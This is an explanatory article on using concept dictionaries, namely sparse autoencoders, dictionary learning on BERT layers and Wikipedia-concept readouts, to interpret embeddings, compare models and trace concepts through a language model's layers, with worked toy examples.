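# Using concept dictionaries to compare embedding models and follow concepts through a language model's layers

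## Embeddings, layers and dictionaries of concepts

An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a neural network assigns to an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. Engineers build embedding models to produce these vectors. A search engine, for instance, embeds a query and a large collection of documents, then returns the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. None of this requires knowing what the individual numbers mean, and mostly they mean nothing to a person.

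A concept readout is any procedure that turns such a vector into a list of concepts, such as "team sports" or "cities", each with a strength. Researchers can use a readout to look for concepts that one model encodes and another does not. Language models have similar vectors at every layer, so researchers can also use a readout to study where in a model a concept appears, persists or changes.

### From tokens to a sentence vector

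Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts compute their output from the current vectors and add it to them rather than overwriting them.

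Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Because layers only add, information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and the paper reports tentative evidence that some neurons and attention heads do this. So a concept that appears at both layer 5 and layer 20 may have been carried along unchanged, or the layers in between may have removed it and added it again.

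A language model has one vector per token at each layer, but a search engine needs a single vector for the whole text. Common methods are to average the token vectors or to keep only the last token's vector. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token is the only position with access to the whole text. The choice of method affects what a readout can find. If one token in ten carries a concept at strength 1 and the others don't carry it at all, the averaged vector carries it at strength 0.1.

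### Why raw coordinates do not compare

Suppose model A embeds a text about a football club and its home town as (0.8, 0.6). The concept "sport" lies along (1, 0) and "city" along (0, 1). A concept's strength in the text is the dot product of the text vector with the concept's direction, calculated by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Model B is model A with all its vectors rotated by 90 degrees.

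| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Text vector | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| "Sport" direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "City" direction | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Sport readout | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| City readout | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two models' vectors for this text encode exactly the same content, but their cosine is 0, since 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Comparing raw coordinates would therefore wrongly suggest that the models have nothing in common here.

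Real models have this freedom too. Multiply all of a model's word embeddings by some invertible matrix, multiply the weights that follow by its inverse, and the result is an identical model with entirely different coordinates, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out. The residual stream can likewise turn as a whole, provided every matrix that touches it turns too. Two training runs therefore have no reason to settle on the same axes. (The freedom is a little less complete in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates do carry some special significance in trained transformers, and provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm. That gives nobody a way to line up two models.)

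Other changes to a space affect more measurements than rotation does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes leave them the same. Lengths and distances stay the same under rotation and shifting, but not under a change of scale. Cosines between two directions in the same space also stay the same under uniform scaling, but not when one axis is stretched more than another. If the first coordinate of model A is doubled, the text becomes (1.6, 0.6), "sport" becomes (2, 0), and the cosine between them rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. The text is still 0.8 of the "sport" vector plus 0.6 of the "city" vector, because the amounts in a sum of concept vectors stay the same as long as the concept vectors are stretched along with the data.

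Yao and colleagues also object to the common practice of finding a direction at one layer and reusing it at another because the vectors have the same number of dimensions. They argue that this does not make the two spaces the same, so the reuse needs an explicit map. The objection is weaker within one model than between two. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so any rotation that preserves the model's behaviour must rotate all the layers together, and neighbouring layers share axes in a way that separate models do not. But later layers may still represent a concept in a different direction. The residual stream's magnitude also grows with depth, so a strength of 3 at layer 5 is not equivalent to a strength of 3 at layer 20.

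### Two assumptions: linearity and superposition

Using a dot product to measure "sport" assumes that "sport" is a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In Elhage, Hume and colleagues' version, each feature *i* has a direction Wᵢ, and an input whose features have strengths x₁, x₂ and so on has the vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The vector is linear in the strengths, but the strengths can depend on the input in arbitrarily complicated ways.

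The best-known evidence that models represent concepts as directions is word arithmetic, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Such analogies don't work consistently. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong claim, that all features are directions, from a weak claim that some are. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two open language models, provide counterexamples to the strong claim because they place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak claim is nearly impossible to refute, since finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues want every such claim to name its model,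 layer, feature and dataset, and they list dozens of papers whose methods assume the hypothesis without testing it.

One of their cases shows that a probe can miss a concept that is present. Researchers trained a small GPT on records of Othello games and then looked for the board state in its activations with linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the coordinates. Probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. The activations did encode the board state linearly, but under a description the researchers had not tried first.

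The other assumption is superposition, which means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

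Feature directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other. Reading one feature also picks up part of the others, so one active feature looks like several weakly active ones. This interference is tolerable when few features are active at once, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of it. Purely linear reading needs a wider layer. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for one linear map to work for every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number active. How far any of this carries over from toy models to large ones is unresolved, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues themselves called it very unclear.

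### Sparse autoencoders

If a vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from many vectors. That is dictionary learning, and the usual tool for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another model's vectors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version like this, for an input vector x:

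z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder, which computes one score per feature and uses ReLU to set negative scores to zero. The result, z, holds the feature strengths. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. These columns are the dictionary. Each is the direction for one feature, and there are normally many more features than x has coordinates. The two b terms are constant offsets. The first part of the loss penalizes bad reconstruction. The second part, the L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

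The TopK version drops the penalty, so its loss is the reconstruction error alone. Its encoder, z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero.

The earlier text vector (0.8, 0.6) can be encoded with a dictionary of three features in two dimensions: "sport" at (1, 0), "city" at (0, 1) and "weather" at (−0.28, 0.96). The encoder uses the same three directions, and the offsets are zero. The scores are 0.8 for sport, 0.6 for city, and −0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35 for weather. The text has nothing to do with weather, so the 0.35 is interference, which arises because "weather" lies close to "city" with only two dimensions available. With K = 2, the encoder discards the weather score, and the decoder reconstructs the vector exactly as 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder kept all three scores, the decoder would return about (0.70, 0.94),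 with a squared error of 0.12. With K = 1, only the sport score remains, so the decoder returns (0.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.36.

In the same example, the L1 penalty makes the strengths slightly too low. With λ = 0.2, the correct strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 give a reconstruction error of 0 and a penalty of 0.28. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.5 give an error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.24. Their total of 0.26 is lower, so training moves toward them. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage of every strength toward zero as one reason to use TopK. Another is that TopK lets the user set the number of active features directly, whereas the L1 version requires trial and error to choose λ. TopK also gave better reconstructions at equal sparsity in their tests. In large dictionaries, many features stop activating altogether during training, up to 90% of them without countermeasures. Gao and colleagues used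 two countermeasures to reduce the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

The standard measure of a dictionary's quality is variance explained, which is 1 minus the normalised error. The normalised error is the reconstruction error, summed over a dataset, divided by the error of always guessing the average vector. If the average in the toy example were (0, 0), the K = 1 reconstruction would explain 64% of that one vector. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a normalised error of about 0.21, or about 79% of variance explained, for embeddings of scientific abstracts, using 6,144 features with 16 active per text.

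A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without being meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct every vector by giving each its own entry, but this would reveal nothing. The part a dictionary fails to reconstruct can also matter a great deal. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. A concept missing from a readout may therefore be in the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

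Concept dictionaries can also be learned without a neural network. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab sped up KSVD, a twenty-year-old dictionary-learning algorithm, and found it competitive with sparse autoencoders on all six measures of a standard benchmark. Because such different methods performed similarly, the researchers suggest that both may be near the best performance the problem allows.

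### How a feature gets its label

Training a dictionary produces directions but doesn't name them. The usual way to name a feature is to run a large collection of texts through the model and the dictionary and look at the texts where the feature is strongest. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this step MaxAct. A person cannot do this for thousands of features, so a language model does it instead. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure. Researchers show the language model some texts where the feature is strong and some where it is weak, and ask which concept the strong ones share. They then have a language model mark a set of texts for that concept and measure how well its marks agree with the feature's actual strengths. Labels found this way include "protests or actions of dissent" for news headlines and "a person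 named Katie or Kathryn" for speeches in the US Congress.

The scoring step can miss labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores high on one established test because it covers every case in which the feature is active, and the test gives little weight to the many cases in which "stop" occurs and the feature is inactive. This error gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. It is a particular problem when comparing models, because features from two models could both be labeled "stop" but respond to quite different texts.

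Shu, Wu and colleagues also describe labeling a feature by finding the vocabulary words whose output vectors best match its direction. This suits a language model, which predicts words, but a model that outputs only an embedding usually has no output vocabulary to match against.

### Where the concepts come from

A learned dictionary is one source of axes. A researcher can also fix a list of concepts in advance, such as the categories of an encyclopedia, and measure every vector against each concept. Another option is to collect labelled examples, say a thousand texts that mention dogs and a thousand that do not, and train a linear probe to tell them apart.

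Few methods do better than labelled examples at detecting a concept somebody already has in mind. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The classifiers used the final token's vector in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and those trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than those trained on the raw vector. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a reconstruction can only lose information. They value SAEs for finding concepts nobody had thought to list, which a probe trained on labelled examples can't do. Labelled examples are therefore suited to testing whether model B encodes dates better than model A, but finding out what B encodes that A does not calls for a dictionary, because the concepts aren't known in advance.

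A fixed list of concepts sits in between. Its names are clear from the start and mean the same thing for every model, which makes it useful for comparisons, but it misses any concept that isn't on it. A learned dictionary can turn up unexpected concepts, but its features have uncertain labels and may not be stable from one training run to the next, a question that tests in 2025 and 2026 have examined.

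None of these sources settles whether a model uses the information the readout finds. Lee and colleagues insist that a successful probe shows that information is available in the vector, but that only an intervention, changing the vector and observing the output, can show that the rest of the model depends on it.

### Similarity scores, and what they leave out

There is an older way to compare two models that needs no concepts at all. Feed both the same texts and compute one number for how alike the two sets of vectors are. The most popular such number is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Put model A's vectors in a matrix Z_A with one row per text, do the same for model B, and subtract the average from each column. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the linear version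 as

CKA = ‖Z_Aᵀ Z_B‖² / (‖Z_Aᵀ Z_A‖ · ‖Z_Bᵀ Z_B‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top measures how strongly the coordinates of A vary together with the coordinates of B, and the bottom scales the result. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and uniform scaling, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) sets out, so models A and B of the rotation example score a perfect 1. The two models need not even have the same number of coordinates. CKA earned its popularity: it matched up corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points where several earlier scores had failed, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

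A CKA score doesn't show which concepts two models share. Suppose one model encodes sport and city, each on its own axis, with the two concepts varying independently and equally. In the same way, a second model encodes sport and food, and a third encodes city and food. The first model has a CKA of 0.5 with each of the others, although it shares sport with the second and city with the third.

Superposition further distorts comparisons of raw activations. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that linear CKA depends on both which features each model has and how it packs them. If two models pack the same *n* features into *m* dimensions in unrelated random ways, their expected score is roughly *m/n* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. With 1,000 shared features in 50 dimensions, that is about 0.05. In simulations, pairs of models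 that shared only some of their features sometimes outscored pairs that shared all of them, because the fully matching pairs were compressed more tightly. When Liu and colleagues recovered the features first and compared those, the agreement returned. Random, unrelated packing is a worst case, and models with similar architectures and training data probably pack their features more alike. Still, the vision and language models they tested also agreed more closely in their SAE features than in their raw activations, which is the direction the theory predicts.

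Comparing models by concept requires a shared set of axes. A fixed list of concepts provides one, as do labelled examples if both models see the same ones. Separately trained dictionaries don't share axes, so feature 17 in one has no connection with feature 17 in the other. Comparing them requires either matching their features after training or training a single dictionary on both models.

Tracing a concept through layers requires a rule for when a feature at one layer counts as the same feature at the next. One could match features whose directions nearly coincide, or features that are active on the same texts. These rules can disagree. If a layer moves a concept to a new direction, the features are active on the same texts but their directions differ. A feature can also keep its direction but respond to a wider range of texts at the next layer, in which case only the direction rule gives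 a match. Crosscoders match features during training by learning a single set of features for several layers jointly.

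## 2012 to 2021: sparse codes for word vectors and for BERT's layers

In 2021, before crosscoders existed, researchers fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a language model. They took the method from earlier work on word vectors, which give each word the same embedding in every sentence.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, tried to make the coordinates themselves readable. They took statistics on which words occur together more often than chance and factorised them so that each word had only a few nonzero coordinates, none of them negative. Without negative values, a word's coordinates describe only what the word is related to, and one coordinate can't cancel another. But anyone who wanted readable coordinates had to train this particular embedding. The method didn't help explain word2vec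 and GloVe, the dense word vectors that soon became standard.

### Word senses as a sparse sum

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked on finished dense vectors instead. They were interested in ambiguous words. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, but it has only one vector. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had if someone had labelled every occurrence by sense before training:

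v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3 + …

In their mathematical model of how text is generated, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. If 70% of the uses of "tie" concern clothing, the vector for the clothing sense gets a weight of 0.7.

They tested this by creating artificially ambiguous words. They chose random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the made-up words. With 10 pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

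Knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal its terms, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to v_tie. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words draw on one stock of about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse. The clothing sense of "tie" should then use the same atom as "shoe" and "jacket". They looked for the atoms A_j and strengths α that minimise

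Σ_w ‖v_w − Σ_j α_{w,j}A_j‖², with at most five nonzero strengths per word w

This is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, with a limit on active features much like TopK's, but there is no encoder. They used KSVD, which alternates between choosing the atoms for each word and adjusting the atoms. The Stanford researchers later sped up this algorithm.

For "tie" it returned five atoms. The words nearest to them were:

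- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The clothing sense has an atom, and the drawn-match sense is split between two sporting atoms. The opera atom looks like a mistake, and Arora and colleagues warn that the last one or two atoms are often mistakes. Allowing more than five atoms per word makes this worse. The squared strengths can total at most about the squared length of the word's vector, so some of the extra atoms get strengths too small to tell from noise.

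They also ran the procedure several times from different random starting points, and a large fraction of the atoms were almost the same each time. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless.

To test whether the atoms captured real senses, they took 200 ambiguous words and mixed each word's true senses with senses of other words, making 20 candidates per word. When the method picked four candidates per word, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as graduate students who were not native English speakers. With Murphy and colleagues' 2012 vectors, the two figures were 25 and 28 percentage points lower, but the test didn't measure whether people could interpret those vectors' coordinates. The scoring also used each word's full vector, because there are far more word senses than the 2,000 atoms.

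A fixed word vector mixes all the senses of a word, however well one decomposes it. The vector for "tie" includes some of the football meaning even when the word appears in a sentence about a wedding suit. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word, using the words on both sides of it. Models like BERT replaced fixed word vectors for most purposes, and researchers then applied dictionary methods to them.

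### One dictionary for BERT's twelve layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, wanted to know where in BERT particular information appears, including kinds that nobody had thought to probe for. They ran text through a 12-layer BERT, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, and pooled the word vectors from all the layers into one training set. Then they fitted a single dictionary to the pool. Each vector x, from whatever layer, becomes

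x = Φα + ε, with every strength in α zero or positive

where the columns of Φ are the features, which they call transformer factors, and ε is the error. Their reason for pooling was the residual stream: something written at layer 3 should still be present at layer 9, and the same factor should describe it in both places. Pooling also removes the need for matching, because factor 13 at layer 4 and factor 13 at layer 10 are the same direction by construction.

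The strengths minimise ½‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, which combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, as the loss of a basic sparse autoencoder does. Yun and colleagues had no encoder to compute the strengths, so they used an iterative algorithm, which they ran for 1,000 steps on each batch of 200 vectors. They also gave frequent words less weight when updating the dictionary, so that "the" and "a" would not dominate it. Training took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

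To follow a factor through the network, they gave it an importance score at each layer. For factor c at layer l, they sorted all the word vectors at that layer by the strength of the factor and averaged the top 1,000:

I_c(l) = (1/1000) × (sum of the 1,000 largest strengths of factor c at layer l)

The score therefore measures how strongly a factor responds to its best examples at that layer, regardless of how often the factor is active. A factor active on 1,000 words out of a million can score as high as one active on half of them.

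The scores form smooth curves when plotted against depth, whereas the same plot for BERT's raw coordinates shows no pattern. Yun and colleagues found that factors that peak in the early layers and then slowly decline usually stand for one meaning of one word. Factors that build up slowly and peak after layer 6 respond either to sentence patterns or to structure that spans a long passage. These two kinds have similar curves, so Yun and colleagues had to read the top examples to tell them apart.

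Factor 30 is one of the early ones. At layer 0, before any processing, its top examples contain "left" in every sense, including left wings and left hands. At layer 2 most of them mean "departed", and by layer 4 all of them do. Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus hand-labeled with parts of speech. At layer 4, using only the strength of factor 30 to distinguish "left" as a verb from its other uses gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3%. The comparison slightly favors the factor, because taggers have to handle every word and the factor only had to handle "left". The result is still good evidence that by layer 4 a single direction encodes whether "left" is a verb.

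Yun and colleagues wrote a description of each sentence-pattern factor and counted how many of its top 200 examples matched the description at four different layers.

| Factor and its description | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13: unit conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| 184: institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
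| 195: list of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 225: US place in the form "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
| 42: something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Factor 13 reaches its highest share at layer 10. It is already active at layer 4, where its share is zero, but its top examples at layers 4 and 6 are other parenthetical text, such as a journal's issue number or an actor's name after a character's. Yun and colleagues describe this as a pattern that develops gradually out of its parts. The importance curve can't show this change because it tracks a single direction, so it can rise smoothly from layer 4 to layer 10 while the concept changes from "parenthesis" to "unit conversion". If BERT moved a concept to a new direction midway through its layers, the concept would need two factors, and their curves would look like one concept fading and another appearing.

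Factor 297 is their main example of long-range structure. They show it at layer 10, where it responds to repeated text, such as a passage that mentions the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" twice. They suggest, as an idea for further study, that it detects nearly identical vectors regardless of what the vectors represent. To find which words such a factor depends on, they masked random words in the passage many times, recorded the factor's strength each time, and fitted a linear model that assigns each word a contribution. For another factor, which responds to the opening of a biography, the date of birth, names, family relations and career all contributed.

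### What the labels rest on

People wrote all these descriptions after reading examples. Yun and colleagues tested one of them, "consecutive adjectives", by rewriting a sentence about an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs" and measuring factor 35 at layer 8.

| Change to the sentence | Strength of factor 35 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
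| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| Most of the adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Unrelated sentence containing a quotation mark | 0.0 |

They read these numbers as confirming the label, but removing most of the adjectives weakened the factor less than keeping a full string of neutral ones. We would expect the opposite if the factor simply detected strings of adjectives. Its top examples are nearly all from reviews of films, albums and shows, so "a critic's verdict" may describe it at least as well. Human labellers can evidently make the same kind of mistake as the language models that later replaced them.

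In this test, as in the masking, Yun and colleagues measured how the factor responded to changes in the text. They never altered the factor itself to see the effect on BERT's output, so it remains open whether any later layer uses the direction of factor 30, for example.

### Sparsity at different depths

Readable examples also leave the basic assumption untested, which is that a layer's vectors really are sums of a few features. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, set out to measure this. Counting the nonzero strengths doesn't work well, because many of them are tiny and the count comes out too high. Their preferred measure, the normalised loss, is

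(average of ‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁) / (λ × average largest strength)

When the reconstruction is perfect, the score is the sum of the strengths divided by the largest one. A text with "sport" at 0.8 and "city" at 0.6 would score 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75, a little under two features because "city" is weaker than "sport". Any reconstruction error raises the score. On artificial data with a known number of active features, the measure was accurate up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also gave clearly higher values to data with no sparse structure, such as random noise.

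They then fitted dictionaries at every layer of four small BERT models, called Tiny, Mini, Small and Medium, using sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Every dictionary explained at least 98% of the variance. All the layers were sparse, and the embedding layer, which holds the vectors before any processing, was generally the sparsest. Sparsity fell with depth, meaning each vector needed more features, and rose again near the end.

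Deng and colleagues suggest that the number of features grows through the middle layers and that the last layers keep only those needed to predict the next token. BERT, however, is trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. The explanation could be adapted, since the last layers still have to produce a word, but Deng and colleagues didn't test this. The curve also needs caution. The four models have between two and eight layers, so each provides few points. And the penalty λ should scale with the size of the activations, but Deng and colleagues lacked the computing power to adjust it for each layer and used one value per model. The penalty would then be relatively weaker for a layer with larger activations, making that layer appear less sparse.

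If the pattern holds, a list of the ten strongest features would cover most of an early layer's vector but less of a middle layer's. A concept could therefore drop off the list between those layers even though the model still represents it.

By 2023 sparse autoencoders were replacing the iterative search, and language models had begun to replace people as labellers. The multi-layer sparse autoencoder brought back the shared dictionary in 2024. None of the earlier dictionaries could be used to compare what two models encode. Yun and colleagues' factors describe one BERT model. Deng and colleagues fitted a new dictionary for each model and layer, so their curves show how many features each model uses but not whether the models use the same ones.

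## 2022 to 2023: reading embeddings through named Wikipedia concepts

A dictionary fitted to one model doesn't carry over to another, but any text model can embed the word "Sports". In each model, a researcher can then check how close a given text lies to the vector for that word. Simhi and Markovitch (2023), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, turned this into a method called Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces (CES). They used it to compare models and to follow a text through a model's layers. They posted the first version of the paper in August 2022 and published the final one in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

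### Cosines with concept names

CES requires no training. It needs an embedding model f, a list of concepts c₁ to cₙ, and a rule τ that gives each concept a text, which can simply be its name. The steps are:

1. Embed the text of every concept with the model under study.
2. Embed the input with the same model, which gives a vector l.
3. Take the cosine of l with each concept vector.
4. List the concepts in order of cosine.

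Multiplying l by a matrix M, whose rows are the concept vectors scaled to length 1, computes the cosines for all the concepts at once, each multiplied by the length of l. Dividing M·l by that length gives the cosines themselves and doesn't change the order of the concepts.

In the earlier toy space, M has the rows (1, 0) for "sport", (0, 1) for "city" and (−0.28, 0.96) for "weather". The text at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8, 0.6 and about 0.35. These match the sparse autoencoder's earlier scores, but CES has no TopK step to discard the weather score. The unwanted score can also be much larger. A text purely about a city, at (0, 1), scores 1 for "city" and 0.96 for "weather". A high cosine therefore shows only that the input lies near the concept's vector, possibly because a neighbouring concept is present. Wikipedia has many neighbouring concepts, such as "Government", "Governance" and "Politics".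 Simhi and Markovitch acknowledge in their blog summary, *interpreting embedding spaces by conceptualization*, that other ways of mapping vectors to concepts still need testing.

Each model embeds the concept names itself, so rotating its embedding space leaves the readout unchanged. However, CES relies on the model having a sensible vector for a name of only a word or two. "Style" and "World" are both Wikipedia categories, and it is hard to say how a model should embed either without context. A definition of the concept, or a collection of texts about it, can replace the name.

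Later researchers have tried other readable coordinates. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 method in which each coordinate is a text's similarity to a chosen anchor text, and proposes using yes/no questions arranged in levels instead. If the answer to a fourth-level question is "yes" for both texts being compared, a related third-level question replaces it. In one example, the two texts shared material on education and medical care, and the questions that separated them concerned numerical thresholds and unsafe conditions. These vectors are readable from the start, but they are new embeddings, so they don't explain the ones a search engine already uses, as CES is meant to do.

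### Choosing the concepts

Simhi and Markovitch took their concepts from Wikipedia's category graph, in which each category has subcategories. The top level gave them 37 concepts, the second 706 and the third 3,467. The list of 37 is easy to read but can't distinguish between two texts about football. The list of 3,467 can, but most of its concepts are irrelevant to any one text.

Their alternative is to refine the list only where the texts of interest need it:

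1. Start with the concepts at the top of the graph.
2. Compute the concept readout for a sample of the texts.
3. Find the concept most strongly associated with them.
4. Add that concept's subcategories to the list.
5. Repeat until the list has the desired size.

For a collection of match reports, the result would be detailed about sport and coarse about religion.

Strength of association is a questionable guide, though, because a concept can be equally strong on every text and so distinguish none of them. In a follow-up, *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) chose concepts by variance instead. Suppose "World" has a strength of 0.7 on each of three texts, while "Sports" has strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. "World" is stronger on average but has a variance of zero, against about 0.13 for "Sports". Their algorithm calculates each subcategory's gain by subtracting the parent's variance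 from the subcategory's, and keeps the subcategories whose gain exceeds a threshold. It expands the parent with the highest average gain first. If no candidates remain and the list is still too short, it lowers the threshold and tries again.

For Yelp reviews, the 100 chosen concepts include sensible ones such as "Cuisine", "Pubs" and "Nightclubs", but also strange ones such as "Salt museums", "Chocolate museums" and "Potato museums". Bidusa and Markovitch see minimal noise in this list. A more sceptical reading is that "Potato museums" is there because its vector lies near food, and that a person who sees the name in a readout would learn little from it. The graph also doesn't always run from general to specific. For example, "Sports venue logos" is among the venue categories, although a logo is not a kind of venue.

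Refinement also complicates comparisons between models. Both versions of refinement use the model's own vectors to decide which concepts to add, so two models given the same texts can end up with different lists. Comparing them requires a single list, either fixed in advance or formed by merging their two lists.

### Whether the list preserves the vector's content

Simhi and Markovitch tested in two ways whether the concept vectors keep the meaning of the original embeddings. For a classifier test, they used seven datasets of texts sorted into classes. They compared the decisions of a classifier that received the original embeddings with those of a classifier that received the concept vectors, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

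κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the two always choose the same class, and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Agreement between the classifiers is stronger evidence than equal accuracy that the concept vectors keep the same information as the original embeddings. Two classifiers can each be right on 90% of the texts and still disagree on 20% of them, if they fail on different ones.

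Besides reading off concepts, Bidusa and Markovitch inserted them into a small sentence-embedding model with six layers and 384 coordinates. Between the fifth and sixth layers, they replaced each vector with its strengths on 100 concepts, then rebuilt a vector from those strengths alone. They retrained the last layer to imitate the original model despite the lost information. The table gives results for concepts chosen separately for each dataset.

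| | AG News (news topics) | Yelp (good or bad review) | DBpedia (type of encyclopedia entry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original model | 91.63% | 90.78% | 98.25% |
| Accuracy with concepts inserted | 91.86% | 90.84% | 98.32% |
| Agreement between the two | 95.89% | 94.43% | 98.80% |
| Accuracy with concepts inserted, old classifier reused | 90.92% | 89.50% | 98.09% |

On Yelp, the two models' accuracies differ by 0.06 points, but the models disagree on 5.6% of the reviews. With only two classes, one model must be right whenever they disagree, so each is right and the other wrong on about 2.8% of reviews. Two classifiers of this accuracy with unrelated errors would agree on about 83% of reviews, compared with the measured 94.43%. With equally common classes, these agreement rates correspond to kappas of 0.67 and 0.89. Since accuracy alone can produce a kappa of 0.67, the value must be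 well above that to show that the classifiers make the same mistakes. Another useful baseline would be two classifiers trained on the same embeddings from different random starting points, since those would also disagree on some texts.

Classifier agreement also has a more basic limit, because the classifier doesn't use the concepts' names. If the names were shuffled at random, so that the "Sports" column became "Religion" and the "Religion" column "Chemistry", the numbers and the agreement would stay the same. The concepts needn't be meaningful either. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, and the longest of the three lists has 3,467 concepts. If the concept vectors span the space, l can be recovered exactly from M·l, and the same is true of any other 3,467 texts whose vectors span the space. With 37 concepts, the test is harder to pass, because most of the vector's dimensions are lost.

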